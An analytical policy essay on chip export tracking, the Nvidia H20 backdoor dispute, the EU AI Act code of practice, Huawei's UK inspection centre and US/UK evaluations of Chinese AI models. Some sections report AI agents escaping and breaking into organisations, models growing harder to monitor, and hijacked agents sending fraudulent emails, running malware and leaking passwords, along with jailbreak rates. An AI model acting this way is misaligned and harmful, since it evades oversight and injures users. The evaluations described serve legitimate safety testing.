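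The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to satisfy American export rules. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks" and provide supporting documents. The regulator's grounds, as quoted by TRT World, were that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

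The regulator did not name the experts or publish a test of an H20. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and the regulator used this one to ask for information. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, defended the summons but discussed only what would follow if the chips "really have backdoor risks", according to CTILS's *Experts* (2025).

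The first ground was true, but an unpassed bill was not evidence about chips already on sale. The second had some basis in published research. IAPS had suggested that regulators might one day lock or slow down chips in forbidden places, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) described a future chip that would restrict its own operation in a country under export controls. A basic location check had already been demonstrated on Nvidia's H100, which is from the same generation as the H20, but that did not show that the H20 secretly reported its location or that anyone could turn the chip off.

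Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company also argued against American proposals to require such controls. It thought hackers would eventually find any built-in switch, and compared installing one to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia did not object to monitoring software that customers knew about and controlled.

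Nvidia's denial is hard to verify. Engineers can test a chip for known weaknesses, but a hidden function activated only by a secret signal might never appear in a test. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to oppose controls that would make foreign buyers nervous.

In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool that can show which country a customer's chips are in. The tool was optional, which fitted the distinction Nvidia had drawn. But on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use it for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Those customers will still know about the software, but they can no longer refuse it and keep buying on the same terms.

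### Locating, monitoring and disabling

People arguing over "backdoors" in chips treat three functions as one: revealing the chip's location, reporting what it is computing, and shutting it down on someone else's command.

| Function | What it gives an outsider | In the regulator's stated grounds | Required by the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating the chip | Its rough position | Yes | Yes, by signals or other means |
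| Reporting its workload | Evidence of how the owner uses it | Not specifically | No |
| Disabling it remotely | Power to stop the owner's work | Yes | No |

A location check does not require workload reporting or a remote switch. The landmark needs only the chip's identity and response time. A workload report would need records from inside the chip, perhaps in a cryptographic form that kept the details private, and a remote switch would need the chip to carry out an outside command.

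CAIS Action Fund supports the bill, and its guide, *The Chip Security Act*, quotes a clause that bars anyone from interpreting the law as requiring features that hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The quoted clause means only that the bill does not require these features, although the group claims that the bill forbids them. A company could still add one, and a later law could require it.

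Foster plans to propose such a law in 2027. It would require operators of advanced chips to hold a licence, and each chip to verify its licence before connecting. Withdrawing the licence could work much like a remote switch. This gives Beijing a reason to worry that a tracking requirement would be only the first step, though it does not make the accusation about the H20 true.

### Why Beijing reacted

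In the weeks around the summons, Chinese authorities sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that the guidance was strongest for government and national security work, as one would expect if officials feared foreign access to the chips. In the United States, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy raised a related concern, arguing that compulsory location checks would create new weaknesses in American chips. A person could therefore object to the technology without being hostile to the United States.

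Security is a less convincing explanation for the wider purchasing policy. In January 2026 China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip. Sources told Reuters, as relayed by the Washington Examiner, that Beijing was trying to balance its need for AI against the growth of its own industry. A regulator who thought Nvidia might have hidden a switch in the H20 should also have suspected one in the H200. Support for domestic chipmakers better explains why China treated the two chips differently, because Chinese companies could replace the weaker H20 more easily. But the two motives are compatible if Beijing was willing to accept some risk in commercial data centres but not in government ones.

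A third possibility is that the security complaint was meant to give Chinese negotiators something to trade away. Chen points out in *For Nvidia* that the summons came days after trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after Washington lifted its ban on H20 sales. However, a regulator worried about security would also have had reason to act then, because the end of the ban meant new H20s could soon enter Chinese data centres. The bargaining explanation would be much stronger with evidence that Beijing had offered to drop the complaint in return for a concession, but none has been published.

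Either Washington or Beijing could have caused the later fall in Nvidia's sales to China. Washington approved H200 sales only case by case, and Beijing controlled purchases. By August 2026 Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres was close to zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In November the company said it had stopped selling licensed H200 chips to China, although it had earned $2.4 billion in the region from less advanced chips over the previous three months.

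Chinese officials' worry about sensitive uses was probably sincere, but industrial policy probably had more influence on what ordinary companies could buy. The officials could test the security concern by letting Chinese and American engineers examine the software in an H200. If the engineers found no security problem and the guidance for commercial buyers stayed the same, security would seem to be a minor reason for the guidance.

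### From export controls to a mutual agreement

Reusing location checks in an agreement with China would require more precise measurements. An export officer mainly needs to know that a chip is not in China, which a landmark in Osaka can often show. A treaty inspector would need to know that a chip inside China was in its declared data centre, and a circle with a radius of 933 kilometres is too large to show that. IAPS cites research with typical errors below 10 kilometres, but only where there are many well-placed landmarks. Some of these would have to be in China, where the government could tamper with them. China would have the same concern about landmarks in the United States.

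Treaty verification would also need stronger security than export checks, which are useful even if they only make smuggling riskier and more expensive. IAPS puts treaty verification among the hardest cases, because a government can spend heavily on cheating and may not care if others find out. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, and their method correctly re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips in small tests. Nobody has yet shown that it would work across the millions of chips a treaty might cover.

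Even a location check that worked perfectly could still have a reputation as an export tool. American officials decide which locations are permitted, and companies that want Nvidia's chips must accept their decision, while chips in the United States do not have to report to Chinese servers. Amodei's plan to slow AI development while tightening chip controls gave Chinese officials another reason to associate American safety proposals with containment. A treaty that required China to register all its chips would also expose smuggled chips and perhaps their suppliers, so negotiators might have to offer an amnesty to get an honest count.

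If tracking leads Chinese companies to switch to domestic chips, a system built into Nvidia's products will cover a shrinking share of China's computing power. An agreement would then need similar keys in chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers, and each government would have to trust keys installed by the other side's companies.

Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a chance to test tools that could later support an international agreement. This is a good argument because negotiators rarely have years to wait while engineers build a verification system. Scher and Thiergart rated location checks of this kind as highly feasible but expected them to take two to four years. If chipmakers start now, both sides could later consult a record of false alarms, costs and attempted evasion. Inspectors have already learned from the alleged fraud with the dummy servers that they should switch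 equipment on and not just read its labels.

Arms control offers some support for this view. Reconnaissance satellites were first used for spying, and both superpowers later relied on them to verify limits on missiles. But satellites could photograph missile bases without the other side's help, while a chip's location can be checked only if the chip is connected and someone lets it reply. Working hardware would shorten the technical part of the negotiations, but China would still have to agree to use it.

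China would be more likely to agree if both countries' chips were checked against landmarks that they ran together, and if a body that neither controlled ran the registry. The agreement would also have to say what happens when a chip fails a check. If the result were a joint inquiry, China would have to do little more than prove where the chip was. Under a system like the one Foster is planning, the owner could lose the use of the chip.

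## AI companies asked to sign foreign rules

American AI developers that want European customers must follow European rules, just as companies abroad that want American chips must accept American rules about where the chips go. The European Union's AI Act, a law passed in 2024, applies to any company that offers an AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to obey part of that law, and invited developers to sign it. Developers that don't sign the code must still obey the law.

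### What the safety chapter requires

The code covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and are built into other companies' products. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every developer of such models. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced ones, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

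*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety duties for developers. A developer first writes a framework for managing severe risks. For each model, it must then consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It tests the model, compares the results with limits it set in advance, and may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must normally bring in independent evaluators, and it must protect the model's weights from theft.

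The developer also sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these companies. If something goes badly wrong, the developer has two to 15 days to send a first report, depending on the harm. The two-day deadline applies to serious disruptions of critical infrastructure.

Some of the duties concern how a developer organises itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides independent assurance. The developer must describe this division in its framework and give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A regulator can therefore learn how the developer makes decisions as well as what its models can do.

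Most of this evidence comes from the developer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that three civil society groups complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The groups wanted the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

### How signing relates to the law

A company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove their compliance in other ways. The Act also requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

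Suppose a company has decided to stay in Europe. It gains by signing when

K_code + E < K_other.

K_code is the cost of following the code, and K_other is the cost of proving compliance some other way. E is the extra exposure from making specific promises that a regulator can quote back. This inequality has no term for access to the European market, because a company can keep its European customers without signing.

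The EU market matters more to the earlier decision to stay in it. Suppose a company has worldwide sales of $50 billion, a fifth of them in the EU. The largest fine for breaking these rules is 3 per cent of worldwide sales, or $1.5 billion. If the company's profit margin is 20 per cent, it makes a profit of $2 billion a year in the EU, so even the maximum fine would cost it less than leaving for a year.

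### Who signed and who refused

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first list of signatories on 1 August 2025. By September 2026 the Commission's list had shrunk to 21 full signatories, still including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI, Elon Musk's company, had signed only the safety chapter. Neither Meta nor any Chinese developer was on the list.

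Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the code. He complained that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that, by its own terms, the code offers guidance on existing obligations "without creating new ones". But the code is more specific than the Act. For example, the Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, while the code sets deadlines in days.

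Kaplan's complaint about uncertainty has some support too. The Commission published its explanation of who should be responsible for risk in October 2026, more than a year after the code and almost three months after enforcement began. The explanation concentrates on the measure that divides up responsibility because that measure most needed clarifying. Companies that signed in 2025 promised to follow it without knowing how the Commission would interpret it.

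xAI said when it signed that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions overreached. All three chapters had the same foreign sponsor, so xAI's choice is good evidence that it objected to particular duties. Google had similar worries about copyright, and also feared that the rules could slow approvals and expose trade secrets. It signed everything.

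| Party | Main complaint about European rules | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Legal uncertainty and duties beyond the Act | Refused the code |
| xAI | Copyright and harm to innovation | Signed the safety chapter only |
| Google | Copyright, delays and trade secrets | Signed in full |
| US government | Foreign control of American companies and unfair trade | Pressed the EU to change course |

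In July 2026, Meta agreed to sign a different European code, on labelling AI-generated content. Writing for the company in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026) warned against a growing number of labels and more regulatory complexity. But Meta had been labelling such content since 2024, so the new code required little change. Its objection in 2025 was evidently not to signing European codes in general.

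### Washington's argument and the companies'

The American government objected more broadly. In a February 2025 memorandum, President Trump complained that foreign rules and fines for American technology companies violated American sovereignty and exposed sensitive information to potentially hostile regulators. In April 2025, the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft code. Trump has also accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* notes.

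The charge of discrimination is weak when applied to the rules themselves, which also bind Mistral. But the rules affect American companies more, because those companies make most of the models advanced enough for the safety duties to apply. European officials also want local companies to catch up. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, says Europe must develop its own models faster to avoid depending on American and Chinese ones. American critics can reasonably suspect that this aim influences enforcement, much as Dong suspects that industrial policy is behind American safety standards. To prove it, they would need evidence that the Commission treated a European company more leniently for the same conduct.

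Meta has used the government's language, but mostly in other disputes. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg promised to work with Trump against governments that were "going after American companies". That April, after the Commission fined Meta €200 million under a competition law, Kaplan accused it of trying to handicap successful American businesses and compared its demands to a tariff. When Meta refused to sign the AI code three months later, Kaplan relied mainly on the legal arguments. A fine is easier to present as an attack on America than a voluntary code that Google and Microsoft were about to sign.

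The other large American developers signed the code even though the US government opposed it. Some of them shared parts of Meta's complaint, so signing didn't necessarily mean they liked the code. Their decision shows that an American company could ignore its government's complaint about foreign control when it expected cooperating to be less burdensome than refusing.

Meta and xAI had already accepted similar duties from foreign governments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where both promised to set limits on severe risks and publish their safety policies. Britain and South Korea sponsored those promises but could not fine anyone for breaking them. The Commission would have that power from August 2026. This suggests that Meta cared less about whether the rule-makers were foreign than about whether a regulator could use its promises against it.

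### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in Europe, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). These powers apply whether or not a company has signed the code.

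On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen later said that one set, on safety, went to about ten companies with the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among those that received questions. The safety requests concerned:

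- how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- how they respond to safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor a model's use after release

The other set concerned copyright and training data. Virkkunen said there were about 20 recipients, while Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported more than 30. Many developers had published only a brief summary of their training data, or none. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine it for failing to reply.

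The Commission learns less from these requests than it would from an inspection, but it still has to protect the answers, because a full account of how a laboratory guards its weights would help a thief steal them. Virkkunen said the Commission had not contacted every developer because it already had a close dialogue with some of them.

The Commission then turned to the summer's escapes by AI agents. In October it asked OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic about tests in which its models had broken into three organisations. It later asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission received their replies on 24 November.

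By early December, according to unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg, the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, though these might not begin until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies, and the Commission had not fined either company. The legal question is difficult because the incidents happened during testing. The Act exempts some research done before a model goes on sale, but its rules on systemic risk also cover dangers that arise during development.

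OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code in full, but signing did not spare them this scrutiny. This weakens the idea that the Commission is punishing companies that refused to sign. It might still strengthen the American complaint, because the first two companies to face formal proceedings would both be American. But both had disclosed serious incidents, which is reason enough to question them first. How the Commission treats a European or Chinese developer that reports something similar will be a better test of discrimination.

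### Chinese developers and European customers

Chinese developers have avoided both European codes. Writing on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Zhang Ying (2026) found that they were also missing from the roughly 190 signatories of the labelling code. The only Chinese-owned signatory Zhang could identify was Lenovo, which mainly makes computers.

Lack of European interest does not explain the absence. Zhang describes growing demand for Chinese models, which are cheap and can run on customers' own machines. Siemens has extended its work with Alibaba's cloud business and built Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software. European buyers also became more wary of American suppliers in June 2026, when the Trump administration briefly restricted exports of Anthropic's most advanced models.

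Zhang thinks Chinese developers are under pressure from two governments. If they sign and expand in Europe, Beijing might restrict exports of their best model weights. If they stay away, they face higher compliance costs and lose their say in how Europe interprets its rules. This account is plausible, but it is Zhang's analysis, not a reason the companies gave.

A simpler explanation may apply to the safety chapter, since not every well-known Chinese model reaches the Act's threshold. Engineers estimate the computation used in training as

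C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) active at each step and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Zhang treats leading Chinese models with at least 70 billion parameters as subject to the full safety duties, but size alone does not settle the matter. Newer models may well have crossed the line.

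Developers of smaller models still have duties on copyright and training data. Those that release their weights openly are exempt from some of the paperwork, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that this exemption does not cover the most advanced models. A Chinese company whose model crosses the threshold therefore cannot avoid the safety rules by releasing its weights openly.

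### The Seoul promises and the Chinese ones

Chinese companies have signed foreign safety promises before. Zhipu AI was one of the 16 companies that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed a separate set of promises drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with a government think tank. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei among them, along with all three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul text.

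| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | British and South Korean governments | Chinese industry alliance |
| Testing | Assess severe risks before and during deployment | Rigorous tests, including simulated attacks |
| Limits | Define intolerable risks in advance | Processes to identify and reduce risks |
| If the risk stays too high | Do not develop or deploy the model | No equivalent promise reported |
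| Openness | Publish a safety framework | More transparency and outside oversight |
| Penalty for breaking the promise | None | None |

Fourteen of the 17 companies signed only the Chinese text. They did not necessarily all reject the Seoul promises, because some may never have been invited. DeepSeek, for instance, was little known abroad in May 2024. All 14 accepted safety teams, testing and some outside oversight when the sponsor was Chinese, so they were not avoiding safety duties altogether.

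The Chinese text is weaker on the promises that could be most expensive for a company to keep. Concordia AI finds that the Seoul commitments put more emphasis on thresholds for critical risks than the Chinese text does. A company that has named an intolerable risk in advance may have to cancel a product, while a company that has promised only to identify and reduce risks can nearly always claim to be doing so. The Chinese companies therefore seem to have changed some of the duties as well as the sponsor, though they may have had little say in the drafting.

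Companies that signed in Seoul did not necessarily keep the hardest promise, which was to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. In March 2025 METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frontier safety policies. None of them were Chinese, and several non-Chinese signatories were also missing.

The Chinese sponsor, a government think tank, asked signatories for evidence. It told them to send details of their safety teams and tests by 15 March 2025, and gave OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies as examples. Foreign ideas were evidently acceptable when a Chinese body made the request. Outsiders cannot tell how complete the answers were.

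### How much market access explains

Market access is a better explanation for why companies obey the AI Act than for why they sign the code. Meta refused to sign despite its large European business, and companies signed in Seoul although no government had offered them market access in return. Wanting to look responsible or to influence later rules probably mattered more in Seoul.

A company's incentive to sign depends on its type of business as well as its size. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell AI to other companies, which may have to explain to their own regulators how a model works. A supplier's signature reassures these customers. Meta gains less from signing because it earns most of its money from advertising.

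Alibaba is an exception to this pattern. It has a cloud business in Europe and counts Siemens among its customers, but it has signed neither code. It did sign the Chinese commitments, whose sponsor had ties to the ministry that oversees its industry. A Chinese developer may value approval at home more than an easier relationship with the EU.

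## AI companies tested by foreign governments

The European Commission has so far mainly asked AI companies for documents, but some governments test foreign companies' products themselves. The Chinese equipment maker Huawei paid for a centre where engineers with British security clearance searched its products for flaws. American AI developers let a British institute test models before release. American officials test Chinese models, often without needing permission.

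### Huawei's centre in Banbury

Huawei makes equipment that carries phone calls and internet traffic, and British officials worried about relying on a Chinese company for it. In November 2010, under an agreement with the British government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned and funded the centre and supplied it with the source code of its products (the programs as its engineers had written them).

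The government decided who worked at the centre and what they examined. The staff, who numbered 38 at the end of 2018, needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, chose which products they examined. The NCSC's chief executive chaired an Oversight Board, set up in 2014, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked that the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. The arrangement also protected Huawei's secrets, because the company's own security teams approved the building as a safe place for its code.

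The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) found that the centre had provided assurance that the risks from Huawei's equipment were under control. The Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) offered only "limited assurance". The centre completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British phone companies. Some flaws from earlier versions remained in newer ones.

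The engineers also could not confirm that the source code they had read was the code running in British networks. To do that, they had to turn the source code into working software and compare the result with what Huawei had shipped. Huawei's process for building software was too disorderly for this to work on a useful scale. Testers of AI models have a similar problem confirming that they have the model a developer will release.

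The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. This helped Huawei, because a British intelligence agency's opinion carried more weight than the company's denials. But the same report also helped Huawei's opponents. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), a law firm's note to clients, said the British report added significant technical detail to American officials' concerns.

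The defects alone did not lead Britain to exclude Huawei. In January 2020, ten months after the critical report, the government still allowed phone companies to use Huawei equipment under safeguards that included the centre's work. In May the United States tightened its export rules on goods made abroad with American technology. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), the NCSC feared that the new rules would prevent it and the centre from providing enough assurance about some products. On 14 July the government announced that phone companies would have to remove Huawei equipment from British 5G networks by 2027.

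The official reason was therefore that inspection might no longer work, but American policy had created that problem, and Washington had also been pressing Britain to drop Huawei. It is unclear from the timing how much of the decision was technical. American sanctions also reduced the inspection centre's productivity until November 2020, when Huawei moved it into a separate company. The centre was on the American trade blacklist because it belonged to Huawei.

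In that last year, Huawei did much of what the inspectors had asked. It fixed every vulnerability the centre reported and supplied software for eight product builds that the engineers could link to the source code. The Board still found no overall improvement towards the quality the NCSC expected.

Inspections in Britain gave Huawei expert reports on its mistakes and evidence against the charge of sabotage. For several years, they also gave Britain a reason to keep buying Huawei's equipment. But inspectors can only judge a product, so they cannot promise how the maker's government will behave in a crisis or stop a third country from cutting off the maker's supplies. A similar arrangement is likely to protect another company's sales only while the host government wants to manage the risk rather than remove it.

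### American models in British hands

Britain's AI safety institute became the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's purpose as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe advanced models are. British law does not require developers to submit a model before release, so the institute depends on agreements with the companies.

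Testers usually reach a closed model through the developer's systems, without taking a copy of the weights. They can still get more access than a paying customer. In July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared a Chinese model with closed American ones. They switched off the system-level safeguards that the public versions of the American models keep on, to find out the most these models could do (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

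UK AISI publishes some of its results but does not always name the companies. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* mentions one set of tests in which the institute tried to jailbreak several unnamed models, or trick them into ignoring their safety training. Some took up to seven hours to break. Anonymity protects a developer from the kind of publicity that Huawei received every year.

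American developers and officials have complained far less about these tests than about European rules. This may be because Britain is a close ally, so the American government has less to fear if British officials learn a secret. But most members of the European Union are also American allies, and Americans still complained about the AI Act.

The tests are also voluntary. Unlike the European Commission, UK AISI cannot fine a company or keep a model off the market. Meta made safety promises to Britain and South Korea but refused the EU code, which fits this explanation. However, Huawei also agreed to be tested, because it risked losing British sales, whereas American developers can turn UK AISI away without losing their British customers.

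Developers have a reason to continue with the tests when the results help them fix flaws before criminals find them. But usefulness does not explain why so few people call the testers intruders. Huawei's engineers also received useful reports, and what the Oversight Board published still hurt the company.

The most important reason is probably that the developer controls access. It decides which version of a model to share, for how long, and which safeguards to switch off. This limits both the company's risk and what testers can find out. *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* states that high-quality evaluations require good access. Apollo Research (2026), a private evaluator, warns that without deeper access, governments and outside testers may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. Some of the goodwill towards UK AISI may therefore last only as long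 as it cannot demand more access.

American companies have not complained of foreign interference over Britain's voluntary tests, perhaps because the two countries are allies or because the companies can refuse. Britain could find out which by making the same tests compulsory. If the companies then complained, that would show the alliance was not the reason for their earlier silence.

### American evaluations of Chinese models

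CAISI's tests of Chinese models had a competitive purpose from the start. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 required CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models, and its other tasks include assessing the state of international AI competition. CAISI published its first results on 30 September 2025, summarised in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models' weights, so a foreign government can test them without the company's cooperation.

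Some of the tests measured hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and handed over users' passwords. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

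In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". CAISI also reported that one American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, and that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives. A company choosing a model needs to know whether it will leak passwords and may also care about price, but price has nothing to do with security. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) attributed the phrase "adversary AI" to the report itself, so Lutnick's language affected how readers in Hong Kong first heard of the findings.

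Independent evidence nevertheless supports the security findings. According to Lingua Sinica, DeepSeek's own technical papers show that its model was up to three times as easy to jailbreak as comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. Researchers at the China Media Project also obtained instructions for making explosives and poisons through DeepSeek's website, even though DeepSeek adds filters there that the downloaded weights lack.

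CAISI went on to test newer Chinese models, once together with UK AISI.

| Model and developer | Report | Capability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, DeepSeek | September 2025 | Best American model solved over 20% more hacking and software tasks | Much easier to hijack and jailbreak |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot | December 2025 | Best Chinese model so far, but behind the American leaders | Not reported |
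| V4 Pro, DeepSeek | May 2026 | About eight months behind | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | July 2026 | Similar to an American model from December 2025 | Mixed results |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot | July 2026 | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack; best American models averaged 28.5 | Did not stop it from attempting attacks |

To estimate how far a model is behind, CAISI borrows a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of different difficulty. It gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ. On a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, the chance of solving a task is

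p = 1 / (1 + 10^((δ − θ)/400)).

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and gave it 800 points, compared with 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so it would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

V4 Pro matches American models only two months old, according to DeepSeek's own figures. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, the scores were 44 and 78. Developers can choose public tests that suit their model, or the model may have been trained on the questions. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, which makes it harder to accuse CAISI of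 choosing them to embarrass DeepSeek.

Later CAISI reports also included results that did not favor American companies. V4 Pro cost less than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's full assessment of GLM-5.2 found that publicly available hijacking attacks never worked on it. An agency that only wanted to help American sellers would have had little reason to publish either result.

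The joint test of Kimi K3 was more limited, because the way the model was hosted allowed the two institutes to run only some of their tests. They published the results on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released the model and before its weights were due to become public. K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. A firmer result came from 41 tests based on real browser flaws, in which K3 never achieved full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

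Politics may still affect which results CAISI publishes. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, complained that CAISI had lost two directors in four months, one of them after four days. He also cited press reports that it had stopped publishing its findings on Chinese propaganda and that officials had blocked some of its assessments. He wanted CAISI to resume the propaganda tests. A Chinese developer could conclude that the tests it faces depend on what the US government wants from China at the time.

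Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) criticises the wider debate as almost entirely "in the language of competition". It points out that a ban on Chinese models would do nothing about incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, in which an American company's model ran on American chips in an American data centre.

### How Chinese companies and officials answered

The Chinese government's angriest replies were to a different American accusation, that Chinese developers had improperly trained their models on American models' answers. The Associated Press (2026) reports that the commerce ministry accused Washington of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry" after American agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai in September 2026. The foreign ministry complained of "smears". These replies did not address how easily a model could be hijacked, so they are weak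 evidence of how the Chinese government sees the tests.

In February 2026, Chinese industry insiders said that Chinese companies were reducing the risks of AI in their own way and that nobody should judge them through a Western lens, according to The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*. They had a commercial reason to object. tech360.tv's *Chinese AI Companies Defend Their Safety Practices Amid Western Criticism* notes that more than ten countries had banned or restricted DeepSeek.

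Their argument is strongest on political content. As Samm Sacks of the research institute New America wrote in November 2026, Chinese rules require public AI products to follow "core socialist values". CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English. A model with a perfect score on this test might break Chinese law. The argument is much weaker on hijacking, because an agent that gives away passwords harms a customer in Shanghai as much as one in Chicago.

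Chinese developers also accept testing by their own government. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that most new public models must be registered and pass a series of tests before release. But Chinese law does not require tests for whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. The article also cites Concordia AI's finding that only five of China's ten leading AI companies reported any safety test results between June 2025 and May 2026. If more of them did, foreigners would have something besides American assessments to judge them by.

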